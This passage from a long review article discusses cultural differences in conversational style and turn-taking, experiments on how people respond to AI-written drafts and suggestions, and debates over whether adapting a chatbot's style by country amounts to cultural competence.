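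Even within English, the best system scored 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans. The human scores hardly varied between groups, so the gap probably comes from the models rather than the target. Telling the models how a particular speaker usually pauses and responds did not help. When the researchers swapped the profiles of speakers with opposite habits, the models' timing barely changed.

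No benchmark here sets a target for a culture separate from its language. Fukuda and colleagues list nine turn-taking benchmarks, including their own. Seven cover only English, one covers English and Chinese, and theirs covers English and Japanese. Most of their timing scores reward the same behaviour in both languages, such as answering as quickly as possible, so testing in Japanese does not by itself apply a Japanese standard. The one exception compares the timing of each reply with that of the original partner's reply in the recording, so the Japanese models have to match Japanese people.

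Current models are too inaccurate for such a target to reveal much about whether a model has the timing of one country or another. On that measure, the best English model was off by 1.4 seconds on average and the best Japanese one by 1.9, while the averages for Japanese and Danish speakers are less than half a second apart. Thebaud and colleagues found average delays of between 1.0 and 2.7 seconds in seven models answering English questions, so most people would find these models slow whatever their culture.

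### Language, culture, task and pair

If a model does learn the timing of Japanese recordings, it may have picked up features of the language, the culture, the kind of conversation, or the particular speakers. Most comparisons mix these together. In *TEIDAN*, Mori, Inoue and colleagues (2026) recorded groups of three discussing open questions, such as what to take to a desert island. The average turn lasted 2.95 seconds in Japanese and 4.65 in English. But the Japanese speakers worked or studied in the same laboratory, while the English speakers were strangers, and Mori and colleagues say that the relationship between speakers could account for the difference. The English speakers also came from thirteen countries and lived in Japan, so they had little culture in common.

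The type of conversation clearly affects turn-taking, even within one language. Jiang and colleagues recorded English speakers in six types of conversation, from arguments to storytelling. Backchannels ranged from 3.1 a minute in arguments to 5.2 in casual talk, a difference nearly as large as that between English and Japanese podcasts. If the Japanese podcasts were more casual, that could explain most of the gap in backchannels, but less of the gap in turn length. The average turn varied only from 7.9 to 10.5 seconds across the six types, while English turns in the podcasts were twice as long as Japanese ones.

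Cavalcanti and Skantze measured how much average offset depends on who is talking, using 10,950 phone calls between American strangers, many of whom took part in several calls with different partners. Sex, age and topic each explained less than 1% of the variation, while the individual speaker explained about 13% and the pair about 42%. A speaker's average offset was closer to their partner's in the same call than to their own in other calls.

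Each pair spoke only once, so the 42% includes effects specific to that call, such as a bad line or a shared good mood. The study also does not measure cultural differences directly, because all the calls were in American English. The average offset varied between speakers and calls with a standard deviation of 228 ms, about half the full gap between Japanese and Danish. If other languages vary as much, many Danish speakers will answer faster than some Japanese speakers, and adjusting to the current user would help a model more than adjusting to the user's country.

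A better study would separate these causes. Researchers could record bilingual people such as Karen and Sato doing the same task in both English and Japanese, each with several partners, including friends and strangers. If Sato's timing changed with the language, the language or its conventions would be responsible. If he kept Japanese timing in English, as people often keep an accent, a model that relied on the language of the conversation would be wrong about his timing.

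### What remains in text chat

When someone types to a chatbot, pressing send ends their turn, so there is no overlap and there are no ordinary backchannels. Only the first of the three rules still operates, because every message selects the model to go next. The model cannot let a remark pass or wait to see whether the user has more to say.

Some people put a greeting, an explanation and a request into one text message. Others send "Hello" and wait for a greeting in return. Still others spread the request over three messages, and a chatbot that answers the first interrupts them, as a voice assistant with a short silence threshold can interrupt a speaker who pauses. These habits may well differ between cultures, as well as between age groups and messaging apps.

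The length of a turn is also still a choice. Shamsaie and Modarressi found that where people would give a backchannel of about 1.1 seconds, speech models typically talked for 8.4 seconds. A chatbot does something similar when it answers "OK, thanks" with three paragraphs. Reply length is easy to measure, but to score it fairly, a researcher would need to know how long a reply people in each country want and allow for the user's own conversational style.

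How people open and close a conversation also depends on convention. Sato's email begins with thanks for Tanaka's hard work, and a chatbot that went straight to the Friday would skip a step that he expects. A chatbot also replies to every message, so the user has to end the conversation by not answering. Someone from a place where people normally thank each other several times before finishing might find this abrupt or feel obliged to keep going.

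A clarifying question can prevent a mistake, but it also demands something of the user. If Sato writes that a deadline "is possible", an assistant could ask whether he means that he will miss it. The question helps a colleague who needs to know, but it makes Sato say openly what he had chosen to hint at. A test could count how often a model asks before it answers, then ask users in different countries which questions they welcomed. It would also have to cover whole exchanges, since in taarof a refusal that is right at the first offer may be wrong at the third.

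The tests of written replies described earlier measure almost none of this across cultures. *CultureConverse* and Liu and colleagues' experiments run over several turns, but they score helpfulness or obedience to a norm, not how long the model's turns were, who ended the conversation or when the model asked a question. Findings from speech are a poor substitute. Before Ohashi and colleagues could train their Japanese speech model on 43,739 existing text chats, they had to have a language model rewrite them all, because people had typed things they would not say aloud.

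## Experiments on how people respond to a model's style

Most of the tests so far judge what a model produces without measuring what people do with it. If a chatbot drafts an email that is too blunt for the user's boss, the user might soften it, discard it or send it unchanged. To find out which, researchers have to give people from different cultures model-written text and record what they do with it.

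### Three emails to a boss

For *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Shintaro Sakai and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with office emails, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data. The 86 Japanese and 89 American participants all had full-time jobs. Each wrote three emails in their own language to an imaginary supervisor they had supposedly known for years. They asked for three days off at short notice for a friend's wedding in one email, objected to a change in how a project collects data in another, and turned down a new assignment in the third.

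Everyone wrote the first email unaided. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get a ready-made draft to edit or ignore. One draft was direct and the other indirect (low-context and high-context, in the researchers' terms), and the order varied between participants. The scenarios also rotated, so nobody wrote the same email twice.

GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the drafts in advance. In the direct wedding draft, the writer says that missing the event "is truly not an option for me", while in the indirect one the writer apologises five times and calls the request selfish.

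### Markers per 100 words

To measure style, Sakai and colleagues counted markers, words and phrases that make a message less direct or ease the burden on its reader. They listed eight kinds of indirectness, such as hedges, understatement and rhetorical questions, and twelve kinds of mitigation, such as apologies, thanks, intensifiers and offers of a way out. One bilingual coder counted them in every email. The score is

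score = 100 × (indirectness markers + mitigation markers) / number of words

Dan's email has 19 words, and a coder might find two markers in it, the question "Does that work for you?" and the word "Thanks", for a score of 10.5 markers per 100 words. Sato's has 56 words and perhaps seven markers, for a score of 12.5: the ritual thanks for hard work, two apologies, "very", the mention of how busy Tanaka is, "I wonder whether I might be permitted" and the humble closing. The scores are close because a short email needs very few markers to reach a high rate.

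The score also mixes friendliness with indirectness. "I hope this email finds you well" counts as a ritual phrase, and "I truly appreciate it" counts as both thanks and an intensifier, so a warm but direct American email can score as high-context. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that their two components are hard to separate.

The coder scored English translations of the Japanese emails, checking them against the originals. This puts both groups on one scale, but the scale doesn't include Japanese verb endings. A translation may drop the humility of a humble verb or express it with an extra word such as "humbly". Comparing emails by the same person is safer than comparing the two countries, as long as all of that person's emails are translated consistently.

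### What happened to the emails

Without help, the Japanese participants scored significantly higher than the Americans, mainly because they used more intensifiers, polite request forms and apologies. The drafts then changed the scores as follows:

| Writers | Draft | Change from the unaided email | Share of the final email taken from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Direct (mismatched) | −3.70 | 86.9% |
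| Japanese | Indirect (matched) | +0.23 | 90.4% |
| American | Direct (matched) | −0.53 | 94.5% |
| American | Indirect (mismatched) | +4.90 | 93.7% |

Both groups changed far more when the draft did not match their culture. Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft influences people most when it is culturally mismatched, and that this applies to Americans as much as to Japanese people. The difference is clear, but copying alone could produce most of it.

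Suppose Americans normally use 6 markers per 100 words and Japanese people use 10. Suppose also that the direct draft has 5.5, the indirect draft has 10.5, and everyone sends the draft unchanged. The Americans' scores would change by −0.5 with the direct draft and +4.5 with the indirect one, and the Japanese scores by −4.5 and +0.5. These invented figures are close to the real ones, even though every writer treated both drafts the same way. A mismatched draft can produce a larger change without being more persuasive, because it starts further from the writer's habits.

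The published analysis also suggests that people copied the drafts. For every extra marker per 100 words in someone's unaided email, the change in their score was lower by 0.93. This figure would be 1 if everyone had sent the drafts untouched, because the final score would not depend on the writer's habits, and 0 if the drafts had shifted everyone's usual style by a fixed amount. However, one email is a poor measure of a person's habits, especially when it deals with a different situation, and this would raise the figure even if nobody had used a draft. A second unaided email from each person would have shown by how much.

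Copying the drafts does not fully explain these results. The Americans' two assisted emails differed by 5.43 markers per 100 words, and the Japanese writers' by 3.93. These gaps should have been about equal if everyone had sent the drafts unchanged. Japanese writers also kept significantly less of the direct draft than of the indirect one, while Americans kept about the same amount of both. Sakai and colleagues suggest that too little deference to a superior does more harm in Japan than too much does in America, and that Japanese writers therefore had more reason to edit. The two drafts may also have differed less in Japanese than in English. Scoring the Japanese drafts could check this.

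The experiment gives little evidence that mismatched drafts are especially persuasive, but it does show that people seldom correct them, which matters just as much to the boss who gets the email.

### Would this happen at work?

The shifts would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because Sakai and colleagues chose drafts that differed as much as possible. They had the three models write 54 drafts for nine scenarios, half from English prompts and half from Japanese ones. For each type of email, they kept the scenario with the widest gap between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring drafts. Across all 54 drafts, the average score was 7.75 for English prompts and 10.48 for Japanese prompts, a difference about half as large as the one between the Americans' two assisted emails. Scores also varied by model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher in English (8.65) than GPT-5.5 did in Japanese (8.08).

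The three direct drafts in the experiment came from English prompts, and the three indirect ones came from Japanese prompts. The researchers then translated the drafts so that each group could read both kinds. Someone who asks in Japanese for a Japanese email would therefore usually get something closer to the matched draft. A mismatch is more likely when a person writes in a second language, as Sato does to Karen, or when a tool composes in English and then translates.

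The drafts also differed in content. In the direct wedding draft, the sender asks for Wednesday to Friday off, while in the indirect one, the sender asks for Thursday evening to Sunday. In the direct draft about data collection, the sender offers to test the new method on a small scale, while in the indirect one, the sender only asks the boss to think again. Some writers may have kept a draft because they liked its proposal.

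The analysis includes only people who clicked the button for a draft both times, which was 86 of the 89 Japanese participants but only 89 of the 139 Americans. Some of the Americans who never clicked it wanted to use their own words or did not trust AI with a delicate matter. The American result therefore describes people who were already willing to use a draft. They also knew that no boss would read the email, so they had less reason to rewrite it than they would at work.

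### Liking, approving and going along

Participants also said which draft felt "more natural or appropriate". Among the Japanese, 42 chose the matched draft, 16 chose the mismatched one and 20 found both equally natural. The Americans were less decided, with 27 choosing the matched draft, 20 choosing the mismatched one and 36 finding both equally natural. The lead of 27 to 20 could easily be due to chance.

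The question combines two judgments, whether someone likes a style and whether they think it appropriate. Someone may dislike an apologetic email and still think it right for a particular boss. Being influenced by a style is a third matter, because a busy person can send a draft without liking it or thinking it appropriate. Tenzer and colleagues had their Japanese readers rate appropriateness and willingness to comply separately, but a willingness rating is only a reader's prediction of what they would do.

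### Suggestions while typing

A model can also change an email by suggesting a few words at a time as the person writes. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied 60 Indian and 58 American writers, all working in English. About half wrote without AI, and the rest saw grey suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key. Everyone wrote about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

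On average, accepted suggestions made up 53% of the text in Indian participants' assisted pieces and 42% in Americans'. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two nationalities apart from embeddings of the texts. For the leave request, which mentions no festivals or film stars, its accuracy fell from 82.9% on unaided emails to 60% on assisted ones. That is only slightly better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian", since Indians wrote 36 of the 65 assisted emails.

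This shows that the emails became more alike, but not which group moved towards the other. To find out, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unaided writing. With suggestions, Indian writing became more similar to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing became more similar to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small. Writing within each country also became more uniform. The most natural reading is that everyone moved towards GPT-4o's style, which is somewhat closer to American habits than to Indian ones.

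The significance tests overstate the strength of the result because they treat every pair of texts as an independent observation. The unaided comparison uses 2,784 pairs from only 53 people. Embeddings capture content as well as style, so part of the change in the leave requests may come from the reasons people gave. Corrected grammar is an unlikely explanation, since the suggestions did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian texts.

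The essays are better evidence that the content became blander. One Indian participant, who wrote about Diwali without suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who wrote with suggestions, described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". This resembles the drift towards neutral style in translation, although here a person approved every phrase.

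The two writing experiments measure style differently, so a shift towards American habits on one measure may be a shift away from them on the other. For example, "finds you well" was among GPT-4o's most frequent suggestions for the leave request. Agarwal and colleagues would see an Indian writer who accepts the phrase as moving towards a Western style, but in the Japanese-American experiment the same greeting counts as a high-context marker.

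### What people say they want

Surveys are a cheaper way to learn about preferences. An early survey about AI in general, *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024), asked Chinese, European American and African American respondents to imagine their ideal AI. The Chinese respondents cared less about controlling it and more about feeling connected to it than the European Americans did, and the African Americans resembled both groups. A wish for connection doesn't determine how an assistant should talk, because people may differ in whether they feel closer to a blunt friend or a tactful one.

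Newer data cover more people but still do not measure preferences about conversational style. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between replies to everyday requests, such as travel tips and help with writing. The replies expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country, most people's choices fell near the middle, and substantial numbers leaned in each direction. The same method would work well with replies that differ only in directness.

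Another approach is to let people describe what they want in their own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who each wrote about 40 words on how an AI model should behave. These answers can show whether people mention tone without being asked about it. But all the participants spoke English, and the sample averaged only 20 people per country, or fewer if Britain and the United States are excluded.

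Survey answers about directness don't always match the usual picture of a culture. *Revisiting preferences for communication styles* asked 599 adults in Britain and the Arab Gulf states how they like to communicate online with other people, and both groups leaned towards directness. This may reflect how people behave online. People may also find it easier to approve of directness in a survey than in a message that criticises their work.

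People may also want a different manner from a machine than from a colleague. *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (2024) asked Japanese and American respondents to write imaginary conversations with a voice assistant. Technically experienced Japanese respondents more often addressed it in *tameguchi*, the plain speech used with friends. It is unclear whether these respondents would want plain speech back, as from a friend, or polite forms, as from a shop clerk.

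### Robots and agents that hint

Researchers began to vary directness in experiments with robots well before the current chatbots. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) describes an experiment by Rau, Li and Li in which German participants preferred a robot that disagreed with them explicitly, while Chinese participants preferred one that disagreed implicitly.

*When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010) instead measured how far a robot's recommendations changed people's decisions. Chinese and American participants worked on a task with a robot that gave its recommendations either explicitly or implicitly, and they were more likely to follow it when its style fitted the norms of their own culture. This seems to contradict the email experiment, in which the mismatched draft changed people's writing more. Fit probably matters more when people have to be convinced.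 To follow the robot, participants had to give up a decision they had already made, whereas a draft takes effect unless someone edits it.

Miehle, Minker and Ultes (2018), in *What Causes the Differences in Communication Styles?*, moved from robots to a digital assistant. They showed 339 people from Germany, Britain, Poland, Russia and Spain three written dialogues in their own languages, with four possible assistant replies at each turn. The replies were either direct or indirect, and each kind came in a shorter and a longer version. For example, when asked about the weather, the assistant could answer directly ("It will rain") or indirectly ("You should take an umbrella").

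People chose a direct reply 67% of the time, with little variation between countries, from 65% in Germany to 68% in Poland. The rate varied more with the assistant's role, from 51% when it gave expert advice on bathing a baby to 74% when it made small talk. Countries differed more in their preference for length, with Spanish participants choosing the longer replies 82% of the time and Germans 68%.

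All five countries are European, so this is a weak test of cultural differences. An earlier study by Miehle and others found differences between Germany and Japan, though not all of them fitted the standard descriptions of the two cultures. The indirect replies also give different information from the direct ones, so a person who wants to know whether to go swimming may choose "It will rain" because it answers the question, rather than for its style.

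### Live conversations in six countries

In the main experiment of *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own languages, mostly about everyday topics such as food. Participants in the experiments above did not have a real conversation with a language model, and these chats came much closer to one.

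The researchers varied two sets of features. One set made the chatbot informal, with slang, emojis, a human name and replies of uneven speed and length. The other made it warm, with expressions of empathy and questions about the user. Neither set included directness, and because the features in each set were changed together, the results can't show which ones mattered.

People rated the chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale with both bundles than with neither, and they sent more messages. To measure trust, the researchers gave each person 100 points, worth real money, and let them send some to the chatbot. The amount sent was tripled, and the chatbot decided how much to return. People entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least, although 76% of participants in an earlier study by the same team had said they would like a more humanlike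 chatbot.

The results seemed to differ by country. Brazilians responded well to the humanlike versions, while Japanese participants who used the informal version without the added warmth were less inclined to use it again and said they trusted it less. Slang from a stranger may well be irritating in Japanese because the language has levels of formality. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues present these comparisons as exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country. They made 108 comparisons (three versions against the plainest one, on six outcomes in six countries), and about five would come out significant by chance if style had no effect. Earlier studies of humanlike machines also conflict with each other. In one, the more human robots looked, the more Americans liked them and the less Japanese people did. In another, human likeness made Americans uncomfortable but not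 Japanese people.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots in mental Health*, had 394 Americans and 401 Chinese people read conversations in which someone asks ChatGPT for help with anxiety or depression. Petrova (2026) reports in *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* that emojis lowered the Americans' ratings of the information, while the Chinese ratings stayed the same whatever the researchers changed. Many of the Chinese ratings were already at the top of the scale, which left little room to record a preference for one version. A ceiling like this can hide a cultural difference or create the appearance of one. The Chinese conversations were also translated from the English ones, so both groups were judging a style that ChatGPT had produced in English.

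### Friendly and polite chatbots in the United States

Two recent experiments show more precisely that style affects users, but both took place entirely in the United States and did not compare cultures.

Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, had people find an embassy on a map with the help of a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. One version was friendly and encouraging, and the other was direct, brief and businesslike. The friendly version scored 101.9 for satisfaction on a scale from 19 to 133, compared with 95.9 for the direct one. It also helped more people find the right building (76% against 62%). Tone alone may not explain this, because the friendly chatbot also repeated its directions when someone seemed confused. A third group got plain written instructions instead of a chatbot and did best.

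Users' own messages showed only limited signs of the chatbot's style. This supports the view that the email writers' style changed because they kept the draft's words, not because they had learned a new style. Asking them to write another email without help would have tested this directly.

In Cox, Wester and van Berkel's *Polite But Boring?* (2026), 158 people played someone about to make an unwise choice, such as ordering a burger and fries while on a diet, and a chatbot tried to dissuade them. In the diet example, the direct version told them what they should not eat, while the polite version asked whether they had considered fresh vegetables. A third version made a disapproving remark as if by accident and then corrected itself, with frequent use of "um" and "eh".

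The polite chatbot made people less angry and less likely to feel that it was restricting their freedom. It was generally the most persuasive version, but people found it unsurprising and rather dull. The version that stumbled over its words was less persuasive than the polite one but more persuasive than the direct one, and people found it funnier and more engaging. A company that tested only for engagement might therefore choose a less persuasive style.

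"Direct" means something different in each of these experiments. The map chatbot was brief, while the diet chatbot gave orders. A Dutch user might welcome short directions but still resent being told what to eat. To compare cultures, researchers would need to vary brevity and bluntness separately, in each group's own language, and record what people did as well as how much they enjoyed the conversation.

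## Whether adapting style amounts to cultural competence

A developer could use experiments like these to build a chatbot that sets its style by country, so that it is brief with Germans, apologetic with Japanese users and warm with Brazilians. It might well please more people than a chatbot with one style for everyone. Whether it would be culturally competent depends on what the term means. Varadarajan and colleagues note that the term comes from health care, where it describes practitioners who can treat patients with different values. Researchers who apply it to language models disagree about how much cultural competence depends on style.

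### Style as part of competence

People judge each other by conversational style, which is the simplest reason to count it as part of cultural competence. Tenzer and colleagues cite research showing that Americans may take a Japanese colleague's "maybe" for agreement, or miss a criticism because it is indirect. Japanese colleagues may find Americans too blunt and take offence at being called by their first name. Projects run late as a result, and each side can seem rude or dishonest to the other. A model that writes messages like these causes the same problems even if its facts about Japan are accurate and its survey answers match Japanese values.

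Linguists have long treated this skill as part of competence. Zhou and colleagues quote John Gumperz, who defined communicative competence as knowledge of the conventions that speakers need to start a conversation and keep it going. *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026), a study of how AI can help non-native speakers use new expressions, divides communicative competence into grammatical, sociolinguistic and strategic parts, the last being the ability to make the most of limited knowledge. When GPT-4.5 used "Karen-san" for a supervisor, the sentence was grammatical, but the form of address was a sociolinguistic mistake under this division.

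Models can also have the right knowledge and not use it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this with units of measurement. A user might mention buying a thermometer at Fnac, a French shop, and then ask what temperature a thermometer in a photograph shows. The model should answer this user in Celsius and an American user in Fahrenheit. The models named the user's country correctly about 80% of the time after one cue and almost always after two, but they chose the right unit much less often. The gap nearly closed for the larger models when they were prompted to work out the user's background before answering.

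Units of measurement are easier to score than style because a country has an official set. But the result is a good reason to test what models write as well as what they know. Such a test still doesn't show how a model arrived at a suitable style, since a program with the developer's table could have produced the same reply.

### Awareness, sensitivity and competence

Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, complain that researchers use "cultural awareness", "cultural sensitivity" and "cultural competence" interchangeably. To separate them, they drew on three models of how people deal with cultural differences:

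| Model | What it describes | Its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity (Bennett, 1986) | How people experience cultural differences | Six stages: denial, defence, minimisation, acceptance, adaptation, integration |
| Cultural intelligence (Earley and Ang, 2003) | How well people function in diverse settings | Motivation, knowledge, monitoring of one's own thinking, behaviour |
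| Process Model of Intercultural Competence (Deardorff, 2006) | How people learn to communicate effectively and appropriately | A cycle of attitudes, knowledge, skills, inner changes and outward behaviour |

Nejadgholi and colleagues do not assume that a language model has motives or attitudes, so they kept only the parts that can show in its text. Denial, for example, has a recognisable wording, such as "people everywhere are basically the same", whoever or whatever produces it. This left three levels:

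- **Awareness:** the model gives accurate information about a culture.
- **Sensitivity:** its first reply treats cultural differences respectfully and does not make one culture the standard.
- **Competence:** it adapts as the conversation develops and new cues appear.

Their example is a user from Japan who wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. A model might show awareness by explaining which forms of apology suit a senior colleague, and sensitivity by presenting them as common practice rather than a rule all Japanese people follow. The user might then mention that the colleague is an old friend who finds formality cold. A competent model would rewrite the apology to suit the friend.

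A single well-styled email has no obvious place in this scheme. Writing one takes awareness, at least in the sense of having the relevant conventions available. Sensitivity mostly concerns how a model talks about cultures, so it hardly applies to an apology that never mentions Japan. (Havaldar's "stylistic sensitivity" is a different idea and means changing style while keeping the content.) The taxonomy counts shifts in tone and politeness as competence only when they respond to something that comes up in the conversation. GPT-4.5's polite Japanese emails would therefore not count as competence, however much their readers liked them.

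Nejadgholi and colleagues do not apply this distinction consistently. They write that only tests with several turns or real users can measure competence, yet they list Havaldar and colleagues' *Culturally-Aware Conversations* benchmark among the tests that measure it. In that benchmark, the model picks a single reply and nobody responds, so it has nothing to adapt to. The benchmark tests whether the model can choose a style that suits a named country, a skill that falls between the taxonomy's levels.

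Adding turns does not solve the problem by itself. Nejadgholi and colleagues propose a test in which the user reveals something, such as a religious constraint or their community, after the model's first answer, and a judge scores whether the model revises its approach. If the user reveals only that they are Japanese, the developer's chatbot will pass, because it can look up Japan in the second turn as easily as in the first. The new information has to be something the chatbot cannot infer from the user's country, like the old friend's dislike of formality.

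Another limitation, which Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the three older models came mostly from research on expatriates, education and workplaces, and describe culture from the outside. Sato has lived in Japanese culture all his life and needs help writing to his own department head, so a respectful explanation of Japanese hierarchy would not help him.

Other definitions require more. The one in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) includes the ability to question one's own cultural assumptions, biases and power. This makes sense for a doctor or social worker, but it is hard to test in a model, because a model can write a fluent paragraph about its Western bias and then give the same advice as before.

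### Handling an unfamiliar culture

Any list of cultures will leave some out. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) therefore argues that a model should be able to handle a culture that is new to it. The paper extends a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus understands nothing about life on land, but it is very good at spotting patterns in the messages.

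In the extended version, two pairs of friends use the cable, each with their own shared past and way of talking. The octopus learns both patterns, cuts the cable and answers in place of the friends on the far island. Then a third pair is shipwrecked, one on each island, and the newcomer on the near island wants to talk to their friend. The octopus could deny that the friend exists, which would mean refusing service to a whole group. It could answer in a style it already has, which will soon seem strange. It could go back to listening at fixed intervals, but newcomers won't arrive at fixed intervals. Saha and colleagues favour a fourth strategy: the octopus notices that the pattern has changed, keeps the conversation going and learns the new pattern from as few messages as possible.

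They call this ability meta-cultural competence and divide it into two parts. Variation awareness means allowing that the answer to a question may differ between cultures. Explication and negotiation means making clear what one does and doesn't understand about the other person's culture, and finding out the rest.

They suggest measuring variation awareness by how uncertain a model is. "Which side do people drive on?" has no single answer, but the same question about Kenya does. With *p* as the probability of each answer, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

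*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

About two-thirds of countries drive on the right, so *H* is 0.92 when the question names no country, and it should fall to 0 when the question names one. For a set of *n* countries, the average fall is

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ [*H*(no country named) − *H*(country named)]

As a demonstration, Saha and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 25 questions about customs, with and without the names of five countries. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty, as it should, for 48% of the questions about India and the United States, but for only 24% of those about Iran. On average, naming Iran made the model less certain. The average changes for the other four countries were too close to zero to mean much with so few questions.

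This measure would need changing before anyone used it for style, because people in Japan differ in how much directness they like, whereas everyone in Kenya drives on the left. Suppose half of all users want gentle feedback, and 70% of Japanese users do. When a model is told that the user is Japanese, its uncertainty about whether they want gentle feedback should fall only from 1 to 0.88. A fall to 0 would score better on Δ, but it would mean the model treats all Japanese people alike.

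Saha and colleagues did not test explication or negotiation, and they say that how to test them is an open question. Their thought experiment also fits assistants poorly, because the octopus has to hide its ignorance to avoid discovery. An assistant has no such reason to bluff and can ask about what it doesn't know.

### Culture as something people do

Zhou and colleagues object to treating culture as a set of facts about groups. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, a family of theories in which people create and contest culture as they interact. In one of their examples, two Latina high school students from rival gangs meet. Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia is looking at, and Patricia tells her not to speak Spanish to her because Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough. Lupe is using the language to present herself as Mexican, and Patricia is disputing her right to do so. A rule that Latina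 students speak Spanish with each other wouldn't capture this dispute.

Many cultural datasets consist of such rules, written as "In group X, people widely accept belief Y". Researchers often extract them from what people write about cultures online. Zhou and colleagues argue that this method can only collect stereotypes, because people comment on a habit once it has become a recognised sign of a group, and the reputation can outlast the habit. For example, "authentic" Pittsburghers have a reputation for being unpretentious. It goes back to the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

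The argument is strongest against descriptions of cultures. A forum post about how indirect Japanese people are may reflect a visitor's surprise more than Japanese habits. The argument is weaker against records of behaviour, such as the messages by Japanese Wikipedia editors that Havaldar and others used in their translation study. But even an accurate average becomes a stereotype when a system applies it to someone it doesn't fit.

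Zhou and colleagues suggest that much of the current work should aim for localisation, the software industry's term for adapting a product to particular markets, instead of cultural competence. Localisation requires developers to specify what the product is for and who will use it, and this can change which differences between users matter. For a health chatbot, how well users understand medical information may matter more than their nationality.

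By this standard, Tenzer and colleagues' longer prompts are good localisation. They specify the sender, the reader and the task, and Japanese readers found the results more appropriate. A tool that translates emails to supervisors may not need a broader ability. "Localised" is also a more modest claim than "culturally competent", because nobody would expect a localised email tool to work out what a particular stranger wants.

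### A user in Tokyo who wants blunt feedback

Suppose Sato has written a report in English for Karen and asks an assistant, also in English, to be blunt about what is wrong with it. He will get a gentle reply if the assistant bases its style on his nationality, but a direct one if it goes by the language he writes in. The direct reply happens to be what he wants, but a Japanese colleague who wrote in English and hoped for encouragement would get one too.

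*Culture is Everywhere* (2025) points out that a model's poor performance in a language may come from the language itself, a lack of cultural competence, or both. Good performance is equally ambiguous, so a blunt reply to Sato in English would not show that the model had understood him.

His own words are better evidence than either proxy. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of users in Tokyo and 60% in New York want blunt feedback. Half of those who want it ask for it, and 2% of those who don't want it ask anyway, perhaps because inviting criticism seems polite. Among the users who ask, 91% in Tokyo and 97% in New York then mean it, so nationality adds little once someone has made a clear request. Nationality is more useful before the user has said anything, and Saha and colleagues recommend using culture this way, as a first guess that gives way to the user's own preferences.

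Some systems could get this wrong because of how they are designed. In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a model that they call culturally self-aware. It infers a cultural identity from the input and writes itself a prompt, which may call for indirectness and deference in a hierarchical society and for clarity in an egalitarian one. It then checks its answer against the inferred identity and revises the answer if the two don't fit. If the model had placed Sato in a hierarchical society, this check could lead it to soften the blunt answer he asked for.

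Telling a model to infer the user's country before it answers worked for units of measurement, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doing the same for conversational style poses a similar risk because it could make the model stereotype users more consistently. Miao and colleagues chose to study units because units are relatively safe to adapt. They warn that adapting other things could reinforce stereotypes, overlook people with two cultures and override what users want.

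Sato's request for bluntness also covers only how the assistant talks to him, and he may not want to be blunt with other people. If he next asks for help with an email to Tanaka, the assistant should tell him plainly what is wrong with his draft and still write a deferential email. A single directness setting for the whole conversation would get either the feedback or the email wrong.

He also may not want the assistant to talk like a Japanese colleague. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of German dialect speakers to show that people may want technology to understand their dialect without producing it. They also describe Asian American students who used a "foreign" way of speaking both to help their immigrant parents understand them and to mock each other at school. An assistant that copies a user's accent or slang may therefore seem to be mocking them. Some things people say also make little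 sense coming from software. In another of their examples, an AI-generated podcast host mentions films "your grandma might watch". The remark would build rapport with listeners if a person said it, but it falls flat from a model that has no grandmother.

### When softer wording weakens the message

Suppose Sato's report gives a sales total that is ten times too high. These three replies differ in more than tone:

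| Reply | What Sato learns |
|---|---|
| "The sales total is ten times too high. Correct it before Karen sees this." | The error, its size and the deadline |
| "Thank you for sharing such a careful report. I'm sorry to raise this so late, but the sales total is ten times too high and needs correcting before Karen sees it." | The same |
| "You may wish to take another look at the sales figures if you have time." | Only that something might be wrong with the figures |

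The middle reply shows that a model can be gentle without hiding the problem. But a test that scored only politeness or indirectness might rate the last reply just as highly.

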